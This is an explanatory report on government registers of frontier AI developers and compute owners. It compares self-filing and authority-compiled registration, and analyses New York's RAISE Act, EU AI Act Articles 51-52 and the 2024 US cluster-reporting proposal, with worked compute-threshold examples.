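# Registers of AI Developers and Compute Owners: Positive Notification and Catch-All Registration

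## What the registers are for and the two ways of filling them

A register of AI developers is an official list of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and a register of compute owners lists those who own the computing power to train such models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments keep comparable lists in many fields. Food plants and makers of medical devices register with the US Food and Drug Administration, and anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical substance a year in the European Union must register it. AI registers are few and recent, and the plans for them differ on whom to list and who should do the listing.

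Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over large bodies of data on thousands of specialised chips. *Compute* means both this computing power and the hardware that supplies it. FLOP (floating-point operations) is a count of the arithmetic in one training run, while FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine can do each second. A *cluster* is a group of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one task. A *frontier developer* trains models above a legal threshold, which each law sets for itself. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP.

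### Why a government would want to know

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that policymakers knew only what companies chose to tell them about the leading models. As a modest remedy, they proposed finding out who is training the largest models. A legislature can order safety measures for large training runs, but the legal system can penalise a breach only if it knows that the breach happened, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It also needs to know who committed the breach. McKernon and colleagues draw a comparison with ordinary company registration, in which each firm appoints an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf so that a court case can begin.

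A list of compute owners, by contrast, lets a government estimate who *could* train a frontier model, whether or not they have announced one.

Chips are also the easiest of a developer's inputs to follow. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons:

- Thousands of chips in one place need a large building and a great deal of electricity, so officials can detect them.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep other people off it.
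- Anyone can count chips and look up their speed.
- Very few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Data and algorithms are harder to restrict than compute. Once someone has published a method, copying it takes almost no effort, and one person's use does not limit another's. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

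The case for basing a register on chips has weaknesses, some of which Sastry and colleagues concede. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a building's size and power supply alone are weak evidence that it holds AI chips. Knowing who owns the chips also gives a regulator only limited information about how they are used. And a register of everyone's compute would be a prime target for spies.

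### Three lists that are easy to confuse

People use "AI register" for a list of developers, a list of the developers' owners, or a list of compute owners. The developers' owners include parent companies and the *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through other firms. The three lists can contain different names. Sastry and colleagues report that most AI development runs on rented chips, so the company that trains a model is often unrelated to the company that owns the hardware.

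A hypothetical case shows how much the lists can differ. A holding company's subsidiary buys 30,000 AI chips and places them in a building owned by another firm, the host, which supplies power and cooling. The subsidiary then rents the chips out through a cloud company to a developer, who trains a model on them.

| List | What it would record | Who stays off it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The developer, a contact person, the model | The subsidiary, the holding company, the host, the cloud company |
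| Owners of developers | Whoever owns or controls the developer, down to the beneficial owner | Everyone on the hardware side |
| Owners of compute | The subsidiary, with 30,000 chips and the address where they stand | The developer, the cloud company |

The holding company appears only if the compute list also records who owns or controls the subsidiary. Nothing on the three lists connects the chips to the model. That link is in the cloud company's customer records, so proposals for registers often come with a *know-your-customer check*, a supplier's duty to establish who its customer is before or while serving it.

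The host might belong on a separate list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat a registry of chip ownership and location separately from a registry of data centres. They suggest that the data-centre registry might start at one megawatt, which is about what 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips consume. At that rate, the 30,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), builds on the same separation. Owners would keep their chips but have to house them in monitored facilities.

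The lists can also disagree about who is large enough to matter. Suppose each of the 30,000 chips can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. The cluster's ceiling is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 96 days. So in a little over three months the developer reaches the line that the 2023 executive order drew for models. The subsidiary, meanwhile, stays under the line for clusters in a US proposal of 2024, which the law firm WSGR gives as 10²⁰ operations a second. One list gains an entry and the other does not, for the same chips. (Chips three and a half times as fast would bring the cluster over the line too.)

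### A register is not a licence

A register records who is carrying out an activity, while a licence is permission that an authority must grant before the activity starts. McKernon and colleagues want to keep the two separate because licensing works where regulators know which safeguards are effective, and the methods for testing AI models and securing laboratories are still too immature for that. They propose collecting mostly information that developers already have and leaving any licensing scheme for later.

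In practice, a register can work much like a licensing system, depending on the legal consequences of not being on it. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services, and would remove developers from the register for deceptive filings. This is still a register, because nobody judges a model before it is listed. But for a developer who has been removed, the effect is much the same as losing a licence.

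### Positive notification and catch-all registration

Under *positive notification*, the developer or owner must file its own entry, and failing to file is an offence. The law sets a criterion and a deadline. Each company works out whether it meets the criterion and, if it does, sends its details to the authority, which enters them in the register. Under the US proposal of 2024, for example, companies above the threshold were to notify the Commerce Department by email, and the department thought that between zero and 15 companies might qualify. New York's new law on frontier developers also relies on filing.

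Under *catch-all registration*, the authority registers everyone who meets the criterion according to existing records, without waiting for them to file. It has to choose which records to use (a chipmaker's sales ledger, for example), search them for everyone who meets the criterion, and work out which names belong to the same company. A fair version would also tell each company that it is on the list and let it object.

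Neither "positive notification" nor "catch-all registration" is an established term. Hadfield and colleagues use "registration" and Sastry and colleagues use "required reporting", but both mean that companies come forward themselves.

The two designs fail in different ways. If the criterion is low enough to cover the 30,000 chips in the earlier example, positive notification requires the subsidiary to know about the rule, calculate whether it meets the criterion, and send the form. If it doesn't, the register has a gap that the register itself doesn't show. Under catch-all registration, the authority finds the sale in the vendor's books, even if the subsidiary reports nothing. But the invoice may name a reseller, in which case the authority lists the wrong company without realizing it.

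Three measures describe how good a register is:

- *Completeness* is the share of those who should be on the register who are on it.
- *Correctness* is the share of entries whose contents were true when they were made.
- *Currency* is the share of entries whose contents are still true today.

Suppose 20 companies meet the criterion and the register has 16 entries, 15 for these companies and one for a company that never qualified. Completeness is 15 out of 20, or 75%. If one of the 15 also contained an error from the start, 14 of the 16 entries were true when made, and correctness is 87.5%. Two years later, some owners have sold chips and others have merged. If only 10 of the 16 entries are still true, currency is 62.5%.

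An inspector can estimate correctness and currency from the register itself by checking a random sample of entries. Completeness is harder to estimate because the register does not list the 20 in the denominator. Finding them requires *reconciliation*, which means comparing the register with an independent record and settling every difference. One argument that Hadfield and colleagues make for registration is that it separates scrupulous developers from those with something to hide, but it can do so only if somebody has another source to compare with the register.

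### Where the proposals came from

In March 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out a detailed proposal for registering compute, as part of a plan for governments to verify that nobody was carrying out a forbidden training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's chips, which is of little use unless they know every chip the company has. Monitors would therefore build a "chip directory", starting with a count of chips at the factories, fewer than two dozen of which worldwide could make suitable ones. They would follow each chip from holder to holder, with the latest holder answerable for any that went missing, and finally link the chip's identifier to its owner. The directory would need updating whenever a chip was resold or damaged.

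By the definitions above, this is mostly catch-all registration, since the first entry comes from supply-chain records rather than the owner's initiative. Its weakness is that it would start late. Shavit acknowledges that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might never locate, so the register would start out incomplete and improve only as old chips became less important. An essay in the magazine Asterisk that same year, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, cited registers of cars, company shares and nuclear material as precedents for the chip registry.

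In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a register of AI developers filled by positive notification. Developers of models somewhat beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest, would have to confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office.

In September 2024 Hadfield developed the proposal in detail with McKernon, Glasser and Cheng. They added fines set as a percentage of turnover and a duty on developers to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The fines help make the register complete, and the twice-yearly checks help keep it current. Developers would have to register each model before deploying it publicly, so a company that trained a very capable model and used it only internally would not have to register it. Sastry and colleagues had warned earlier that year that the risks from a model kept inside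 the company may be more severe, because it can more easily reach private code and data.

### The objection that compute is a poor guide to risk

Every design above assumes that the models worth worrying about are the ones that need a lot of compute. Many people doubt this, including Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

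Much evidence supports her. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. Specialised models can also be both powerful and small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure Sastry and colleagues give for models like GPT-4. They also cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor.

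A newer version of the objection concerns inference, the compute that a model uses when it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, the main phase of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 is 26.8, even though its training compute never came near a legal threshold. Ord adds that the gains are uneven across tasks and that many techniques hit a plateau, though laboratories keep pushing the plateau back. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

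Defenders reply that although the compute needed for a GPT-4-level model falls each year, the most capable model of any given year will still come from one of the few actors with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps improving models. They also claim less for the threshold than critics suppose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that training compute predicts risk poorly and concludes that, if governments use it at all, it works best as an easy first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Koessler, likewise calls compute thresholds one tool among many.

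This reply is fairly strong for a register, and stronger than it would be for a licence, because a harmless company on the register loses only the time it takes to fill in a form. But it doesn't address small dangerous models, which Sastry and colleagues say need other policies.

The inference argument also applies more strongly to some lists than others. If the developer in the invented case uses its 30,000 chips to run an old model very intensively, its training total does not rise and it may never appear on a list of developers. The subsidiary would still be listed as the owner of 30,000 chips. On the compute side, the argument weakens any list confined to the largest buildings, because inference spreads easily over many sites. Training may spread out too. Scher and Thiergart fear that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, which is one reason they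 prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

Lower thresholds would catch more of this but lengthen the list, which is growing anyway. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. Each revision would change who should be on the register, so a complete register could immediately become incomplete.

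## How frontier developers notify: New York and the European Union

New York and the European Union both rely on developers to notify regulators. New York will list companies, starting on 1 January 2027, while the EU lists models, which developers have had to report since August 2025. A company that trains five frontier models in two years could therefore appear once on New York's list and five times on the EU's.

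### Who has to file in New York

New York's register comes from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final text on 27 March 2026. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law requires a "large frontier developer" to register. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines that term with two tests.

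One test is whether the developer has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. The total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because a developer can meet this test during training, the duty can arise months before the model is finished.

The other test is revenue, which must have exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A ten-person laboratory inside a very large company therefore passes the test, but a start-up funded by investors rather than revenue doesn't, however much compute it uses.

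New York's June 2025 bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It also covered smaller models "distilled" from frontier ones, meaning trained to reproduce what the larger models can do. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version drops both provisions and uses the same thresholds as California's law. A revenue threshold is easier for outsiders to check than one based on compute spending, since listed companies publish their revenue, but revenue is a worse guide to what a company is training.

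The compute test may also have a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it openly, and a second company adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, which makes it a frontier model. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount, so the definition, read literally, covers neither company.

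Some organisations are exempt whatever they train. The amending act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, excludes Empire AI, the state's research consortium, and accredited New York universities doing academic research. Government bodies are also exempt because they are outside the definition of a "person". The act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a developer in Texas whose customers include New Yorkers has to register.

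### What they file and what it costs

The disclosure statement is short. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), it must give:

- the developer's identity and every name it trades under;
- its main address and the address of each office in New York;
- its larger owners, with a cut-off of 5% for private companies and 50% for listed ones;
- three contact people, the first of whom answers questions from the government.

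The statute's list includes nothing about the models themselves, such as how many frontier models a developer has, what they are called or how much compute went into them. The office that runs the register can require more, because the statement must contain any information the office asks for. Unless it does, the register will show that a company says it is over the threshold, but not by how much.

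A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or any reported information changes materially. A new model doesn't clearly count as a material change when the original form didn't mention models.

The state also charges large frontier developers the whole cost of administering the act, in "pro rata shares", though the statute does not define what the shares are in proportion to. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for implementation, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If eight developers split that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million. If two of them did not register, the other six would pay about $1.73 million each. Companies that register therefore have a financial reason to tell the state about competitors that haven't.

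The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without naming their contact people. The wording is unclear about whether the list will include the developers' addresses and owners.

Section 1428 is stricter than an ordinary reporting rule in that it bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file and its fee paid. A company that misses the deadline therefore breaks the law by continuing its normal business, as well as by failing to file. The requirement isn't a licence, since the office doesn't assess the model first.

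### The portal and the office that runs it

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they set up an account, confirm that the person using it may act for the company, and submit the disclosure information.

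DIGIT is very new. When the governor announced the registration plan in September, she also named Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes him as the office's first full-time hire. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

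It is unclear who has registered so far. Infobae's report names OpenAI and Anthropic only as companies that will have to register.

The federal government may try to stop the law. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't strike down a state law, which takes a court or Congress. The new Congress may act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) mentions incoming majorities that have promised federal AI legislation. In late November 2026, both Crowell & Moring and National Law Review still reported that New York's law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

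### What a developer risks by not registering

Press coverage can give the impression that companies face fines in the millions for failing to register. The Paypers (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says the state may also act against companies that don't register. A state spokesperson declined to say how. The governor's press release, carried in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, applies the large penalties to "failure to submit required reporting", which could easily be read to include a registration form.

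The statute points the other way. Only the Attorney General can seek the large penalties, and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) limits her to four kinds of failure by a large frontier developer:

- failing to "publish or transmit" a document that the act requires it to publish or transmit;
- making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own safety framework;
- failing to report a safety incident;
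- breaking its own framework.

Only the first could cover registration. But developers "file" a disclosure statement under section 1428, rather than publish or transmit it. The act uses "publish" for safety frameworks and transparency reports, and "transmit" for the quarterly risk summaries that developers send to the office, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* shows. Section 1428 also has its own penalty. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or fails to correct false information, plus any fees it owes.

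So the better reading is that the Attorney General's penalties don't apply to a failure to register. The lawyers' guide in National Law Review also treats the two penalties as separate, and Davis Polk describes the office and the Attorney General as enforcing different parts of the act.

The act could also be read to punish non-registration with the $1 million penalty. The daily penalty applies "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the act, and a company that uploads a form to a portal is transmitting a document in the ordinary sense of the word. The drafters were also inconsistent in their verbs. The section on incidents requires developers to "report" them, then calls this "filing". But if the legislature had meant to punish non-registration with $1 million, it is hard to see why it added a penalty that takes 1,000 days to reach the same amount. No court has had a chance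 to decide the question.

The penalty clause has other drafting problems. It refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. It also covers companies that operate "in part" in New York, whereas the duty to register covers those operating there "in whole or in part". Read literally, a developer that operated entirely in New York would have to register but would not be subject to the penalty. A judge is unlikely to accept that reading, but a company reluctant to register could argue for it.

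The risk depends on what else the company has failed to do. A developer that obeys the rest of the act and neglects only the form owes $365,000 after a year, plus its fees. One that hides completely will also have published no safety framework and sent no risk summaries, and the Attorney General can sue over both. On 17 November she announced a new unit to bring such cases.

### How notification works in the European Union

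Articles 51 and 52 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls into this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because such capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. New York uses compute as the criterion itself rather than as evidence of capability.

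The procedure in Article 52 begins when the provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) notifies the European Commission. It must do so without delay, and within two weeks at most. The two weeks run from when the model meets the criterion or, if earlier, from when the provider knows that it will. The second starting point matters more because companies book compute well ahead of a large run. According to one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles), they can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will meet the criterion.

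The notification has to include enough information to show that the model meets the criterion. The provider can also argue that the model, despite meeting the criterion, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. A company might argue this for a model that used a great deal of compute to do a narrow range of things. The provider has to substantiate the argument, and if the Commission isn't persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

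New York has no equivalent. A developer's status there depends only on whether it exceeds both thresholds, and a harmless frontier model counts the same as any other.

The Commission can also designate a model with systemic risk that its provider has not reported. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation if it has new reasons.

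Under this report's definitions, Article 52 is positive notification with a small element of catch-all registration. The Commission can list a model against the provider's will, though it doesn't search records to find models. DIGIT has no equivalent power to list companies.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for the first list and doesn't require the Commission to say how many notifications it has received. It is unclear how many models the Commission has been notified of, or whether it has published a first list. Even a published list might be incomplete until August 2027, because providers have until then to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

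### One training run under both laws

| | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What goes on the list | The company | The model |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations, used or intended, and revenue above $500 million | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Deadline | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Two weeks after the model meets the criterion, or after the provider knows it will |
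| What the public sees | Companies that have filed | Models with systemic risk, minus trade secrets |
| Response to silence | $1,000 a day after a hearing, plus unpaid fees | Designation, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The invented developer with 30,000 rented chips can illustrate the timing rules. It gets 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second from those chips, so it crosses the EU's threshold after about ten days of training and New York's after 96. Suppose its management decides on 1 February 2027 to use slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model for worldwide release, and training begins in New York on 1 March.

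In the EU, the provider knows on 1 February that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so it must notify by 15 February, before training starts. In New York, the company becomes a frontier developer on 1 March. If its 2026 revenue was above $500 million, it must have its statement on file by that morning.

Suppose it plans a run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which takes 87 days, and decides near the end to keep going past 10²⁶. Nothing changes in the EU, because the planned run would already have exceeded the lower threshold there. In New York, the company becomes a frontier developer on the day it decides to continue. Section 1428 gives it no two-week grace period, so it is in breach at once unless it has already filed or stops training.

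The revenue test can have the same effect without any change in training. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027 becomes large on 1 January 2028, probably before it has finalized its 2027 accounts.

New York's rule is broader than the EU's in one respect. It covers developing and operating a model, so a company that trains a frontier model in the state and uses it only internally still has to register. The EU's duty falls on providers, who put models on the market, and the Act's recitals leave room to exclude a model that a company uses purely for its own internal processes. Sastry and colleagues were worried about this kind of internal use.

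### Who knows how much compute a model took

The authorities' powers over a company that hasn't notified them are of little use if they can't tell that it should have. In New York, that means showing that a training run passed 10²⁶ operations, or that the company intended it to. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models explain to providers the two usual ways to estimate training compute.

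The hardware method calculates a run's total computation from the chips used and the length of the run. It reverses the calculation that gave 96 days for the invented developer. Suppose an official has somehow learned about the 30,000 chips and their peak speed, but doesn't know how efficiently the chips worked or exactly how long the run lasted. If they achieved between 30% and 50% of their peak speed and ran for between 80 and 110 days, the total is between 6.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.4 × 10²⁶. New York's threshold is in the middle of that range.

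The other method starts from the model. For the usual architectures, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If outsiders think a model has between 0.5 and 1 trillion parameters and trained on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, they would estimate its training compute at between 4.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. This range also straddles the 10²⁶ threshold, and leading developers rarely publish parameter or token counts.

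The cloud company that rents out the chips has better information, because it knows how many chips its customer used and for how long. But only the developer has the complete logs. The cloud company may not know how many of those hours went into one model rather than abandoned experiments, or whether the customer did part of the training somewhere else.

Even the developer has to make judgements, such as whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines allow estimates to be off by up to 30%, so a provider whose model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could estimate 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith and not notify.

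This problem is serious near the threshold but much less serious well above it. If a model took 10²⁷ operations to train, an outside estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and still show that the developer belongs on New York's list. Registers are unlikely to miss the most famous laboratories, but they could miss companies that are training their first model of this size or have kept a large run private.

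The EU has an advantage here because it doesn't have to prove the FLOP count. The Commission can designate a model because it does very well on tests and has many business users. It can also demand documents from the provider, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse. New York has no alternative to its compute test, and the RAISE Act itself gives DIGIT no express power to demand training logs from a company that hasn't registered.

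DIGIT may still pick up clues about companies that aren't on the list. Frontier developers below the revenue line don't register, but they have to report serious safety incidents and publish a report with each new model. Members of the public can also report incidents. An incident report about an unlisted company would be a good reason to write to it. But these clues appear only after a company has released a model or something has gone wrong.

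### Declarations of non-coverage

When a company is missing from a register, the authority can't tell whether it is exempt, unaware of the rule or hiding. A *declaration of non-coverage* separates the first case from the other two by requiring any company that might meet the criterion, but believes it doesn't, to say so and give its reasons.

The EU already does this in another part of the AI Act. Providers of AI systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants, have to register those systems in an EU database. Some systems for these uses are exempt because they do only minor tasks. For example, a program that just sorts incoming applications into categories might qualify. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 131*, a provider that considers its system exempt should register it anyway.

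In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement for systems whose providers had judged them exempt, to save the providers paperwork. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement in a provisional agreement of 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The amended rules entered into force on 27 July. They also postponed the duties for the listed uses to December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many of these declarations providers will file or how many will be correct.

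Such a filing helps inspectors, because the Act lets national authorities use the database to choose which systems to check. A provider can face a fine if it called a system exempt to avoid the rules. A false declaration is also harder to excuse than a missing form, because a company that signed a statement with reasons can't credibly claim that it didn't know about the duty.

Neither section 1428 nor Article 52 requires anything like this from frontier developers. Article 52 comes closest by letting providers contest their classification, but a provider that does so has already notified its model and accepted that it is above the threshold. A provider that believes its model is below the threshold sends nothing.

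Suppose 20 companies are large enough that they might plausibly be training frontier models, and 12 of them register. Without declarations, the authority has to investigate the other eight. If all 20 must either register or submit a declaration, and five of the eight submit one, the authority has to check those five companies' reasons and pursue the three that did neither.

The difficulty is deciding which 20 companies to ask. A declaration is useful only if the duty to make one depends on something the authority can observe. The EU's rule for high-risk systems works this way, because an inspector can usually tell from the advertising that a product is meant for hiring. Training compute isn't visible in the same way. If everyone above 10²⁵ operations had to declare that they were below 10²⁶, the authority would still have to find out who was above 10²⁵.

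New York could instead apply a rule to every company that has more than $500 million in revenue and offers its own general-purpose model to New Yorkers. Each would have to either register or declare that none of its models has passed 10²⁶ operations and that it doesn't intend to train one that will. Revenue and products are fairly easy to observe. The rule would still miss a company that kept its only large model for internal use. A company could also lie about its compute, and an inspector would struggle to disprove the lie for the reasons above.

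DIGIT might be able to require companies to declare themselves exempt without a new law. Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. But the act's existing duties apply to frontier developers, so a company that claims not to be one could argue that the office has no authority to require a declaration from it.

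## How owners of large compute notify: clusters and data centres

Outsiders can rarely measure a training run, but the machines that carry it out stand in a building and draw electricity, so a register of compute owners can use criteria that an inspector could check on site. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that owners report clusters above a certain computing speed, but the proposal seems never to have become law. The European Union uses electrical capacity instead. Its larger data centres have had to report since 2024, and about a third of the EU's estimated total did so in the first round.

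### The American proposal

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. Owners were to disclose each cluster's location and computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. It published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September.

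BIS chose who received the survey, which resembles the first step of catch-all registration. The rule relied on positive notification, so those it covered would have had to identify themselves.

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, any individual in the country, and every organisation set up under US law, including its foreign branches. A Delaware company would have had to report a cluster in Malaysia. Read literally, though, the definition left out a foreign company that owned a cluster in Texas directly rather than through an American subsidiary.

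A cluster counted if it met two conditions:

- a network faster than 300 gigabits a second connected its machines;
- its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was above 10²⁰ operations a second.

The connection could be indirect. If machine A is linked to B, and B to C, all three belong to one cluster.

The executive order set a lower network threshold, 100 gigabits a second, but required all the machines to be in one data centre. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended the order's criteria for a chip registry. The proposed rule seems better in one respect, because it can count machines in separate buildings together. Suppose an owner puts 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in each of two neighbouring buildings. Neither building would reach the order's computing threshold,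 but under the proposed rule they would form a single cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰, provided the link between them was fast enough. The owner could still avoid the proposed rule by slowing that link to 300 gigabits a second, though this would make training somewhat less efficient.

### The quarterly cycle

Companies would have filed on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each notification would have had to list the large training runs and cluster acquisitions planned for the following six months, so an owner expecting a new cluster in September would have reported it by 15 April. The company would have had 30 days to answer the questions BIS then sent, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to answer requests for clarification.

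After a company had reported, it would have had to file again in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to declare. This is similar to a declaration of non-coverage but less helpful, because the requirement would have applied only to companies that had already reported.

The rule's text had two weak points on clusters. First, it covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which, read literally, leaves out a company that already owned one and added nothing to it. BIS probably didn't intend this, since its introduction to the rule also mentions companies that possess clusters. Second, the topics that BIS's questions had to address were almost all about models, covering their training, security and safety test results. They didn't include clusters' location and computing power, which the order had specifically asked for.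 BIS could add questions, and the lawyers at WSGR expected it to ask about cluster ownership and hardware capacity, but a later administration could have dropped those questions without amending the rule.

BIS estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total for all the companies covered, which it described as well-resourced. It estimated that zero to 15 companies would be covered. With 15, the average would be about 330 hours per company.

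### How many chips reach the line

An owner would have multiplied its number of chips by the speed of each to find out whether it had to file. That speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia rates its H100 at just under 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, but newer chips do.

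The table starts with a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits and doubles its speed at each step. The last column applies the same speeds to the 30,000 chips from the earlier example.

| Number format | Speed of one chip | Chips needed for 10²⁰ | Ceiling of 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 50,000 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 25,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

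The rule referred only to operations "for AI training" and didn't specify a number format, although developers have trained with both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Two companies with identical clusters of 60,000 chips could therefore have reached opposite conclusions in good faith. A company counting 16-bit operations would calculate 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and not notify, while one counting 8-bit operations would calculate 1.2 × 10²⁰ and notify. A cluster could also cross the threshold without any new hardware, because training in a shorter format had become normal.

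BIS did settle two other questions about how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, in line with industry practice. Owners also had to leave out any speed gained from sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Chipmakers often advertise the sparse speed, which for an H100 is double the ordinary one, so an owner who copied the advertised number would have wrongly thought that 50,000 chips reached the threshold at 16 bits.

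At 40% of its maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform the 10²⁶ operations that would make a training run reportable too. Suppose a company decides on 16 April to take over an existing cluster and receives it on 1 May. Its next notification is due on 15 July, 75 days later, by which time it could have finished two such runs. Companies plan new clusters much further ahead, so this delay mainly affects sales of existing ones.

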